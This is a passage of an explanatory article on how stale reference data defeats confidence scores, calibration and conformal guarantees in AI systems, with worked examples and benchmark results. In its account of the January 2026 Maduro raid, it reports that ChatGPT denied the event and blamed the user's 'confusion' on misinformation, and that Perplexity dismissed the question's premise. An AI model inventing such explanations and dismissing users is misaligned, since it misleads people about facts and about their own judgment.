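# Why stale reference data defeats confidence thresholds in AI systems, and what designers can do about it

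## Confidence thresholds and the data behind an answer

Many AI systems give each answer a confidence score, an estimate of the chance that the answer is right, and act on the answer only if the score reaches a cut-off called the confidence threshold. If the score is too low, the system might search for more information, decline to answer or pass the question to a person. The score depends on the question and on the system's reference data, which is whatever it takes its answers from, such as documents, database records, saved web pages or facts that a model learned in training. A stale answer was right when its reference data was recorded but is wrong when the system gives it. It can still have a high score because neither the question nor the stored data has changed.

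On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, when major news outlets were already carrying the story, Wired asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT's reply included the words "That didn't happen", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that "there has been no invasion of Venezuela by the United States" and attributed claims to the contrary to misinformation. In Spain, Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) described similar ChatGPT denials through most of the day, even when users supplied screenshots of the news. The AI critic Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google did not make the mistake.

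Wired attributed the error to the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no training data. CJR puts that date at September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used, and Levante-EMV puts it at June 2024. Maduro was in office on both dates. The Tow Center thought this explanation was incomplete. Its staff put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January and got the right answer from a web search, too soon for anyone to have retrained the model. They blame the automated step that decides whether to search. The companies do not disclose how that step works, though a Perplexity spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computation on it.

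The two accounts are compatible. Every model's training data is out of date, but this usually does no harm because a search can fill the gap. The harm came when software had to choose between relying on stored knowledge and looking up current information. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether a confidence score influenced that choice, but a confidence threshold is one obvious way to make it and would be open to the same mistake.

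### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model writes text in small pieces, or tokens, and computes a probability for each one. The most direct kind of score combines those probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, their product is 0.84. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so a designer may prefer the geometric mean, here 0.94. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that token probabilities do not always capture whether the meaning is reliable, and that a commercial service may not expose them. A designer who cannot get token probabilities can instead measure agreement between repeated answers. If the designer runs the same question ten times and eight of the answers agree, the score is 0.8.

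Asking the model for a percentage takes fewer resources, but the percentages tend to be unreliable. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their stated confidence clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which state near-maximum confidence whether or not they are correct.

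The remaining option is a trained correctness predictor. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a separate model that takes in the answer, possibly with the question and context, and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. Other predictors, known as probes, use the language model's internal activations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that such probes score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every right answer is rated above every wrong one. The stated confidence percentages scored near 0.5 on the same questions.

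None of these methods uses information about the current state of the world beyond what the reference data happens to reflect.

### Calibration

A threshold of 0.9 means little unless a score of 0.9 corresponds to some rate of success. That correspondence is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, a score is perfectly calibrated if

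$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

No finite sample can establish this exactly, so evaluators sort answers into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its answers that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

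Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}$ is the share right and $\text{conf}$ is the average score. An invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Average score | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 372 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 48 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

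The ECE is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.035. The scores are about 3.5 percentage points too high, which is a respectable result.

A score can have a low ECE and still be useless for a threshold. Wang and colleagues point out that a constant score equal to overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. In the example, 790 of the 1,000 answers are right, so a system that scored every answer 0.79 would be perfectly calibrated, but a threshold could only accept them all or reject them all. A threshold also needs discrimination, which means that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

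### What a threshold buys

With the scores in the table, a threshold of 0.9 lets the system answer 400 of the 1,000 questions, and 93% of those answers are right. Lowering it to 0.8 raises the number answered to 700 and cuts accuracy to 87%. At 0.6, the system answers 900 questions and gets 82% right. Researchers call the share of questions that a system answers its coverage, and the error rate among those answers its selective risk. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off between them as the fundamental one in this field. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for weighing the harm of an error against that of declining to classify.

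How many questions a system must decline to reach a given error rate depends on the quality of its confidence score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares average token probability with a self-check, in which the model assesses its own answer in a second pass. On the science questions of the ARC-Challenge benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model held to a 10% error rate could answer 0.9% of the questions using token probabilities and 46.3% using the self-check. The self-check helped less on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. When the model answered 80% of those questions, the self-check cut the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%.

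Where to put the threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the link exact with a scoring rule for tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the threshold. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

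which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.5 treats a mistake as costing one point, and a threshold of 0.9 treats it as costing nine.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) rates a whole system with a rescaled version of this rule, in which utility equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − threshold). At a threshold of 0.9, the system in the table has a utility of 0.4 × (0.93 − 0.90) = 0.012, slightly above the zero it would get by never answering. Suppose that 20 of its 372 right answers go stale, while the questions and confidence scores stay the same. Only 88% of the answers are then right, and utility drops to −0.008. The system would do better to answer nothing, but this can't be detected from its confidence scores.

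### Retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents when a question is asked and gives them to a language model to answer from. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) describes the open-web version, in which the system sends the question to a search service, downloads the pages it returns, and passes their text to the model, which writes the answer. A company with its own documents often keeps them in an index. Software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It then converts the question the same way and fetches the passages with the closest embeddings.

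RAG can supply facts from after the knowledge cutoff, but the answer is then only as current as the documents. Ranking documents by similarity does not help much, because similarity carries no information about time. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a store with two notes, one listing a service on port 8000 and another, written after a migration, listing it on port 8080. A question about the port retrieves both, and similarity offers no basis for choosing between them. Caching can also introduce old data. A full web run routinely takes more than three seconds, Mansoor and colleagues report, so operators cache answers and reuse them for similar questions.

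### Three ways an answer goes stale

Before an answer can reflect an event, someone has to record the event at a source, a system has to copy the source, and software has to compute something from the copy. An answer can be stale because any one of these steps hasn't happened yet.

Sometimes a fact changes before anyone records the change. Suppose a bakery's oven breaks and the owner closes at noon, but the shop's website still lists a six o'clock closing time. An assistant that reads the website at one o'clock will send a customer to a closed shop, even though its copy matches the source exactly. Fetching the page again won't help until the owner updates it, unless the assistant learns of the closure from another source.

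More often the source has changed and the system's copy has not. For example, a railway publishes a new timetable on Sunday, but a travel app keeps using the one it downloaded on Friday. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents working over changing company data, gives the example of a cache that serves last month's software licence assignments. How long a copy stays accurate varies enormously. Mansoor and colleagues contrast a country's capital, which a system can reuse for months, with a live sports score, which is out of date within minutes. Fetching the data again fixes this kind of staleness.

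Updating the reference data does not update what the system has already computed from it. Suppose a shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 and adds the new policy to its assistant's documents the same afternoon. The assistant also caches its replies, so the next customer to ask gets last week's reply, with the old 30-day period. An index or a stored total can be out of date in the same way. Singh and colleagues observe that a rule for replacing outdated facts in a system's memory does not update a total the system has already computed; the total has to be recomputed.

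Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can also go stale. Adding new text to a training collection doesn't change them until the developer trains the model again. That may be why, in the test reported in Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, Claude named the iPhone 17 series as Apple's newest even though the iPhone 18 Pro had been announced and web search was available.

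The Maduro case went through these stages within hours. Before the first reports of his capture, no public record contained the right answer. By the time Wired asked, news sites had reported the capture and other chatbots were answering correctly, but ChatGPT's weights still reflected 2024. An engineer who checked only whether the sources were up to date would have found nothing wrong.

### Stale answers and invented ones

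A stale answer was once true and can be traced to a record, whereas an invented answer, commonly called a hallucination, was never true. ChurnBench separates the two by checking each wrong answer against the facts as they stood when the system last read its data. The difference matters when choosing safeguards because many checks for hallucinations test whether an answer is faithful to its source. A stale answer passes these checks because it faithfully repeats an outdated source.

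One reply can contain both stale and fabricated claims. ChatGPT's statement that nobody had captured Maduro was stale, because it had been true throughout the period covered by the training data. In the same reply, ChatGPT attributed the user's "confusion" to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Marcus calls this fabrication, and no record from any date would support it. Perplexity dated its claim that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". CJR concedes that this was technically accurate, but the rest of the reply still dismissed the premise of the question.

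## Why a well-calibrated score misses outdated answers

Suppose a company's assistant has one note about an internal service, which lists its port as 8000. On Tuesday an engineer moves the service to port 8080 and forgets to write a new note. A colleague who asked for the port on Monday and got the right answer asks again on Wednesday. The assistant receives the same words, fetches the same note and computes the same score, but its answer is now wrong.

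This doesn't depend on how the assistant computes its score. Write the score as a function $g$ of the question $q$ and the reference data $D$, and write the right answer as $a^*(q,t)$, which depends on the time $t$. The move to port 8080 changes $a^*$. Since it changes neither $q$ nor $D$,

$$c_{\text{Wednesday}} = g(q, D) = c_{\text{Monday}}.$$

A score that uses random sampling may vary a little from run to run, but it is no more likely to come out low on Wednesday than on Monday.

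A designer can make $g$ depend on data age, so that scores fall as notes get older, but this can't lower the scores of only the outdated answers. Suppose two companies have identical notes of identical age, and only one has moved its service. On Wednesday both assistants have the same inputs, so any formula gives them the same score, including one that uses the date.

A score can miss outdated answers even when its calibration is sound. Evaluators calibrate the score on answers they have checked, so the result describes the period of the check. Applying it to a later period assumes that the facts have stayed the same, and the old sample cannot test that assumption.

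### Estimating change without observing it

A system can learn which kinds of fact tend to change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) uses 4,757 questions, most of them from users of an AI chat assistant, with each answer labelled by linguists as lasting or changeable. A small classifier trained on these labels scored 0.906 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while random guessing scored 0.637. The best general language model scored 0.875 when the researchers asked it whether the answer would last.

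The models' token probabilities carried much less of this information. Across 11 models, the correlation between a question's label (changeable or lasting) and two standard uncertainty measures was only 0.17 to 0.35. A model may therefore classify a question as changeable when asked directly, even though the score on its answer barely reflects that. Including the classifier's output in a confidence score made the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones on some benchmarks and worse on others.

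Mansoor and colleagues estimate the chance that data is stale from its age and the type of question, using a half-life for each type. If half of a company's port notes go out of date within a year, a year-old note has a 50% chance of being out of date. This estimate is sensible for the whole collection, and a designer can use it to decide when to look things up. But a year-old note gets the same 50% whether it is still right or already wrong.

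### What staleness does to a threshold

Take all the answers with score $c$, and suppose the score was calibrated when the system recorded its data, so a fraction $c$ of them were right. Let $s$ be the share of those right answers that still hold, and let $r$ be the share of the wrong answers that have since become right. Accuracy is now

$$c\,s + (1-c)\,r.$$

The second term is usually tiny, because a wrong answer can match the new truth only by luck, for example if a note listed port 8080 by mistake before the move. Ignoring that term, accuracy at score $c$ is about $c \times s$.

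Say 800 answers pass the threshold and 95% of them, or 760, are right. If the facts behind 12% of those right answers have since changed, about 669 are still right. Accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.88 = 83.6%, and the error rate more than triples, from 5% to 16.4%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a scoring rule that can be set to give one point for each right answer and deduct nine for each mistake. Under that rule, the total score falls from 760 − 360 = 400 points to about −510.

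Real drops can be larger. The researchers Zhang and Choi set a threshold for 55% accuracy, but three years later the accuracy at that threshold was between 22% and 27%. This corresponds to an $s$ of 0.4 to 0.5 if staleness explains the whole drop.

The natural response to more errors is a stricter threshold. If $s$ is the same at every score, then the accuracy of the answers above a threshold $t$ is

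$$s \times (\text{average score above } t) \le s,$$

because no average score can exceed 1. With $s = 0.88$, a designer who needs 90% accuracy can't get it from any threshold. Even answers with a score of exactly 1 would be right only 88% of the time. Recalibrating on fresh results would make the scores honest again by multiplying them all by 0.88, and then nothing would reach 0.9.

The problem can be worse than that if the most confident answers are about the fastest-changing facts. The table below reuses the invented system from the last section, which got 790 of 1,000 answers right, and assumes 95 of those right answers have gone stale. In one case, every score band loses the same share of its right answers. In the other, 85 of the 95 stale answers are in the top band, with scores around 0.95, and 10 are in the next band down.

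| Threshold | Answers given | Accuracy at first | After, spread evenly | After, mostly in the top band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 93.0% | 81.8% | 71.8% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 87.4% | 76.9% | 73.9% |
| 0.6 | 900 | 82.4% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| None | 1,000 | 79.0% | 69.5% | 69.5% |

In the last column, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 discards 300 answers and makes accuracy worse.

It is unclear how often real systems look like the last column. They might for facts that are both famous and short-lived. For example, a model may have read a football coach's name in thousands of match reports, and the club may sack him the next month. But some evidence points the other way. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave wrong references to language models that grade answers against a supplied reference. The models followed these references more readily on fast-changing facts than on stable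 ones. One possible explanation in the paper is that models hold weaker or less confident beliefs about things that change quickly. If so, $s$ would tend to be higher at high scores, and a threshold would still be somewhat useful.

### One outdated note, six signals

Designers often respond to a weak confidence score by adding another signal. In the port example, where the only stored record is the old one, the usual signals each fail for a slightly different reason.

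The model copies 8000 from the note. Its token probabilities are high because copying is easy, and they would be just as high if the note were correct.

A model asked to state its confidence as a percentage relies on the same outdated information it used to answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that such percentages may reflect learned rhetoric more than internal uncertainty. Its evaluation also excludes claims whose truth changes over time, so good calibration there is little evidence that the percentages would help a designer catch stale answers.

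A model could in principle allow for the age of the facts it learned in training, but it would need to know how old they are. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists developers' cutoff dates beside the dates the models gave. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021 where Anthropic's date was August 2023, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 where Anthropic's was January 2025. Both models gave dates that were too early, which would at least make a model more cautious.

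An assistant's instructions may affect the confidence it expresses more than the age of its training data does. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) quotes the standing instructions that two companies give their assistants. Grok's instructions state that its knowledge is "continuously updated" with no strict cutoff, while Claude's give a cutoff and tell it to warn users that it often can't know about later events. Two assistants with equally old training data could therefore express different levels of confidence because of one sentence in a prompt.

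**Repeated sampling.** Ten runs on the same note give 8000 every time, so the outdated answer gets a perfect agreement score. Repeated sampling also misses consistent errors that don't come from stale data. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question and separated the errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied. They then tested how well each kind could be detected with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is chance, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The gap is partly due to the study's design, because a measure of spread can't detect errors that were selected for having no spread. More worryingly, repeated errors were as common or slightly more common in larger models,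 while errors that varied became rarer.

Other work finds the same weakness without selecting for it as directly. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that, among answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, agreement over ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a result by Ding on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed. None of these tests involved facts that had changed, but they suggest that agreement measures how settled a model's answer is, and an answer copied from a single note is very settled.

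Adding a second model helps with ordinary mistakes because different models tend to make different ones. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Adding a second model's internal activations to their error detector improved it on every model they tried. But the port error is in the note, so a second model that reads the note will repeat it.

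A checker could instead rely on its own training, but it won't have learned a private port number there, and its knowledge of public facts also has a cutoff. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, found that many models became unreliable on papers newer than their training data. A later cutoff didn't reliably fix this. Qwen3-235B, whose training data ran to June 2025, was still in the group with the highest error rates.

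**Retrieval similarity.** This compares the question with the note, and neither has changed.

**A check against the document.** The note does list port 8000, so the answer passes.

If someone had added the new note without removing the old one, the ten samples might have split between 8000 and 8080, and a confidence score might have fallen. This doesn't contradict the argument, because adding the note changes $D$. But it does make these signals more useful in a system that has both the old and new information than in one that never received the new information.

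### Measurements on facts that changed after training

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested these signals. They took 1,342 facts about heads of government, football and other sports coaches, company chairs and owners from the public database Wikidata, which records when each person or firm took over. They asked six open models, with training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024, about these facts. For each model, they kept the questions about years after its cutoff and measured how well each signal separated facts that had changed since then from facts that had not.

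| Signal | AUROC, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.52 |
| Token entropy | 0.53 |
| Probe trained to detect wrong answers | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy over ten samples | 0.54 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.57 |
| Probe trained on which facts had changed | 0.89 |

All but the last are close to a coin toss, as the same-score argument predicts.

Elbadry and colleagues interpret the 0.89, which looks like a counterexample, as evidence that a model's activations encode whether a fact has changed since training. This can't be literally true for changes after the cutoff, because the developer fixed the weights before those changes happened. It seems more likely that the activations contain clues about which facts are liable to change, and that the probe learned to use those clues from labels the researchers took from an April 2026 copy of Wikidata. The probe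 would then be a good estimator of the kind Pletenev and colleagues built, applied to a model's internals.

The year in the question may also contribute. A later year leaves more time for the answer to change, so the researchers dropped questions about years before the cutoff. Questions for the older models still covered several years, and the probe did best on the model with the oldest cutoff (0.95 for Llama 2) and worst on the three with the newest (0.83 to 0.85).

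The researchers also asked pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between the two models' training cutoffs. The older model's probe gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. This fits the same-score argument well, since only the newer model's training data could include the change.

More encouragingly, wrong answers in the same work that named a former office-holder had higher average entropy than right answers (1.99 against 1.12), indicating somewhat lower confidence. Rejecting answers above the 80th percentile of entropy caught 45% of these wrong answers. The other 55% passed, and 31% had lower entropy than the median right answer.

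These percentages cover only answers that named someone who had left the post before the training cutoff, such as Llama 2 naming Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Answers that named the person in post at the cutoff are much closer to the port example and fall in a separate category. The percentages are also based on small samples of 18 to 190 answers per model. The highest miss rate, 72% for a Qwen model, is about 13 answers out of 18.

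*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examines errors more like ChatGPT's denial of the Maduro raid. The researchers collected true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that came after the training cutoffs of all seven models tested. Each model judged the claims ten times without any evidence, and the researchers kept the claims that models got wrong. Of these wrong verdicts, 33% were identical in all ten runs for Mistral-7B, 51% for DeepSeek-V3, 86% for GPT-4o-mini and 95% for Phi-4. A confidence score based on agreement between runs would give all of these identical wrong verdicts the maximum.

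Because the researchers discarded the claims that models judged correctly, these figures don't give the chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong. They also ran the models at a low sampling temperature, which reduces variation and so makes agreement more likely. The wide spread between models is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

Most of the models in these two studies are small or a few generations old. Elbadry and colleagues tested no models above 9 billion parameters and leave open whether their result holds in the largest models. A larger model might well be better at estimating which facts are likely to have changed, but the argument about identical inputs applies to models of any size.

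### Unusual-input detectors and conformal prediction

Some systems add a detector for unusual inputs, which flags questions that look different from those in its training data. It might flag a question that mentioned "the new port after the migration". It won't flag "Which port is the service on?", because people have asked that many times before, even though the right answer has changed.

Conformal prediction looks more promising because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system returns a set of possible answers in place of a single one, in a way that makes the set contain the right answer at a chosen rate, say 90%. In the standard version, the designer:

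1. collects past cases with known right answers;
2. computes, for each case, a number for how badly the right answer fitted the model's output;
3. finds the cut-off that about 90% of these numbers fall below, with a small correction for sample size;
4. returns, for each new question, every answer whose number is below that cut-off.

The guarantee holds for any model, however poor. But as *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) explains, it requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Data that drift over time break this condition. In the port example, the designer's past cases all come from before Tuesday. On Wednesday the system may still return a set containing only 8000, but the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

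*Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) expresses the problem in one line. If $q_t$ is the cut-off at time $t$ and $F_t(r)$ is the chance that the current error is at most $r$, given the past, then

$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer} \mid \text{past}) = F_t(q_t).$$

$F_t$ depends on the current state of the world, so it changes as soon as the world does. The cut-off $q_t$ stays the same because it depends only on past data.

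It is possible to bound the damage. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves that its variant contains the right answer with probability at least

$$1 - 2\alpha - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\text{TV}}(P_i, P_{n+1}),$$

where $\alpha$ is an error level that the designer picks and $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and no drift, the guarantee is 90%. Now suppose that 12% of questions have acquired a new right answer since the past cases and nothing else has changed. The distance is then 0.12 for every past case, and the guarantee falls to 0.90 − 0.24 = 66%. Actual coverage may be higher, since this is only a floor. But a designer can't even compute the floor without knowing how much has changed, which is the missing information.

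Coverage can fall sharply when cases stop being alike. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for predicting chronic kidney disease, with a 90% coverage target. Four met the target on patients from the original dataset, but coverage for all five was between 21% and 25% on patients from a different hospital database. This is an extreme case, because moving to another population is a much bigger shift than most facts undergo in a month.

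Published results for language models don't usually test for this. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) notes that evaluators typically generate the calibration and test cases under the same settings. With matching settings, coverage averaged 90.2% across eight small models, almost exactly on target. Coverage got worse when only the settings for generating answers differed, with the same questions and trained models.

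Some versions of conformal prediction are designed for drifting data. Many of them adjust the cut-off in response to errors, so someone must supply the right answers to recent questions. They can't adapt until a colleague reports that port 8000 no longer works.

### The Confidence Gate Theorem

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, asks when a higher threshold is certain not to reduce accuracy. Let $c(X)$ be the score of a case $X$, and let $\text{acc}(X)$ be 1 if the system gets it right and 0 otherwise. Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the cases that pass a threshold $t$:

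$$SA(t) = E[\text{acc}(X) \mid c(X) \ge t].$$

The theorem states that $SA(t)$ never falls as $t$ rises if and only if there are no inversion zones. An inversion zone is a band of scores whose cases are more accurate than the cases above it. Formally, for every $a < b$,

$$E[\text{acc}(X) \mid a \le c(X) < b] \;\le\; E[\text{acc}(X) \mid c(X) \ge b].$$

The proof is short. Take two thresholds $t_1 < t_2$. The cases above $t_1$ consist of the cases above $t_2$ and the cases in between. If $w$ is the share above $t_2$ and $m$ is the accuracy of those in between, then

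$$SA(t_1) = w \cdot SA(t_2) + (1-w) \cdot m.$$

The weighted average is greater than $SA(t_2)$ exactly when $m$ is, so moving up to $t_2$ lowers accuracy in that case and does no harm otherwise.

Doku acknowledges that the conditions are simple and "essentially require that confidence means what it should". Designers can use them to check a system on held-out data before deployment. The invented system above fails this check when the stale answers are mostly in the top band, because that band is then 71.8% accurate and the one below it is 76.7% accurate. When the stale answers are spread evenly, the system passes because accuracy still rises with the threshold, although every accuracy figure is about 12% lower than the designer expects. So the absence of inversion zones doesn't show that a threshold delivers the expected accuracy, and a check on old data won't reveal inversions that appear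 later.

Doku explains why thresholds fail by distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. Structural uncertainty comes from having too little data, as with a new customer. Contextual uncertainty comes from something missing from the data, such as a change since the system collected it. A count of past observations is a reasonable guide to structural uncertainty, but it may not measure contextual uncertainty at all, because many old observations can describe a situation that no longer exists.

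The main test uses MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings. Doku trained a model to predict ratings from the earlier data and tested it on 20,000 later ones. The confidence score for each prediction was the number of past ratings by the user or of the film, whichever was smaller. He then dropped the least confident 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of predictions and measured the error on the rest, using root mean square error (RMSE), where lower is better. With a good confidence score, the error should fall at each of the five steps. Doku counts any step where the error rises as a violation.

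| Confidence signal | RMSE, none dropped | 10% dropped | 25% dropped | Violations out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 | 3 |
| Number of past ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 | 3 |
| Recency | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 | 2 |
| Predicted size of error | 1.027 | 1.022 | 1.016 | 1 |
| Disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 | 1 |
| Counts and recency, logistic regression | 1.027 | 1.035 | 1.043 | 4 |

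The abstract's main result is that counts produced as many violations as random abstention, and that ensembles (several models trained separately) or recency features cut them from three to one or two. These numbers are very small. A useless score gives a flat, noisy curve that should rise at roughly half of the five steps by chance, and some of the violations are changes of about 0.001 in the error. The results come from one dataset and one split by time, and the tables give no margins of error.

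The error values show a difference that the violation counts, tied at three, do not. Dropping the 25% of predictions with the fewest past ratings left a higher error among the rest than dropping none or dropping predictions at random. Dropping by ensemble disagreement reduced the error by about 2%. Recency helped on its own, but combining it with rating counts made the results worse, apparently because the combined model relied mostly on the counts.

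For comparison, Doku ran the same test with users who were new to the system. The error fell at every step, and dropping the least confident quarter of predictions cut it from 1.057 to 1.012. In a test on 10,000 hospital records, higher thresholds also raised accuracy steadily, from 35% with no threshold to 98.6% for the most confident 0.9% of cases. Confidence thresholds worked well in these settings, where the main problem was missing data.

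Doku also tried recalibration, dividing the later ratings into four blocks in time order and resetting the thresholds for each block using the one before. This gave 14 violations, against 11 with fixed thresholds. He concludes that recalibration fails because drift scrambles the ranking of predictions, which new thresholds can't repair. His reasoning is sound, but the comparison supports it less than the totals suggest. The extra violations all came from the first block, which had no earlier block to recalibrate on. In the other three, recalibration had nine violations and fixed thresholds had ten, so recalibrating made almost no difference.

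Doku acknowledges that the evidence for failure under drift comes mainly from this one dataset. The dataset also covers film preferences, which shift gradually, while a port number changes all at once. The result for counts seems most likely to carry over to language models, since a fact that appears many times in old training text can earn a high score for much the same reason as a film with many old ratings. The ensemble result is less likely to carry over, because five language models that read the same outdated note will all answer 8000, whereas five rating models can disagree about a user whose tastes are hard to predict.

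## Measuring how often a system gives stale answers

Designers can't use confidence scores to measure how many answers have gone stale. They have to compare the answers with information newer than the data the system used, a step that most tests of AI systems leave out.

### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Researchers usually build a test and its answer key from the same fixed set of documents. As Singh and colleagues point out, no system can give a stale answer on such a test, because nothing changes after the system reads the documents. Suppose the company in the port example had written a test on Monday, with 8000 as the right answer. Its assistant would still pass on Wednesday, after the move to port 8080, while an assistant that had learned of the move would fail.

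Public benchmarks have the same weakness. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) picked out the questions in five popular benchmarks whose answers can change, and compared the answer keys with web searches from July 2025. In four of the benchmarks, 24% to 37% of those answers no longer matched. One key from 2023 lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses the point. GPT-4o-mini lost points this way on 20% to 24% of the changeable questions in these four benchmarks. About a fifth of the questions in TruthfulQA are changeable, so the old key lowered the model's overall score by about 4.5 percentage points.

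These figures are rough. When people checked 105 of the search results, only about 90% were accurate, so some of the apparent changes are search errors. The paper also reports that 64% of the changeable answers in the fifth benchmark, BoolQ, were out of date, which conflicts with its other results. GPT-4o-mini matched the web answer on 78% of these questions, including 17% where it contradicted the answer key. It therefore matched both the web and the key on the other 61%, which means the two can disagree on at most 39% of the questions.

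A better answer key lists the old answer beside the new one, so an evaluator can count current answers, outdated answers and other mistakes separately. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, lists both answers and also includes places that the reform left unchanged. Those places act as a control, because the reform doesn't explain a model's mistakes about them.

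Evaluators should score the final answer as well as the documents that the system retrieves. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory systems for AI agents on 468 public facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. For every question, two of the systems returned the same top result, but one of them also returned older versions of the fact further down. When language models saw no dates, the answers they wrote from that system's results were less accurate, by 30 percentage points for one model and 66 for another. In 13 of 42 comparisons between memory systems, the system with more current top results produced less accurate answers.

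### How ChurnBench identifies a stale answer

ChurnBench, the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, simulates a company that changes after an AI system has stored copies of its data. The changes stop before the system answers any questions. The procedure has five steps:

1. A simulator plays out the company's software licensing day by day. It writes every hire, departure, licence reassignment and price change to a log, and it never edits or deletes an entry.
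2. Software builds the company's databases by replaying the log up to a chosen date. The AI system makes its stored copies from these databases.
3. The clock moves forward to the day of the questions. If scheduled refresh is on, the system copies each kind of data again whenever its refresh interval runs out.
4. The system answers the questions and records when it last refreshed the data behind each answer.
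5. A program works out the right answer from the log twice, once for the time of the question and once for the time of that last refresh.

No language model takes part in the grading. Write $G(t)$ for the right answer at time $t$, $T$ for the time of the question and $T_{\text{eff}}$ for the time of the last refresh. An answer $a$ is a freshness error, the paper's term for a stale answer, if and only if

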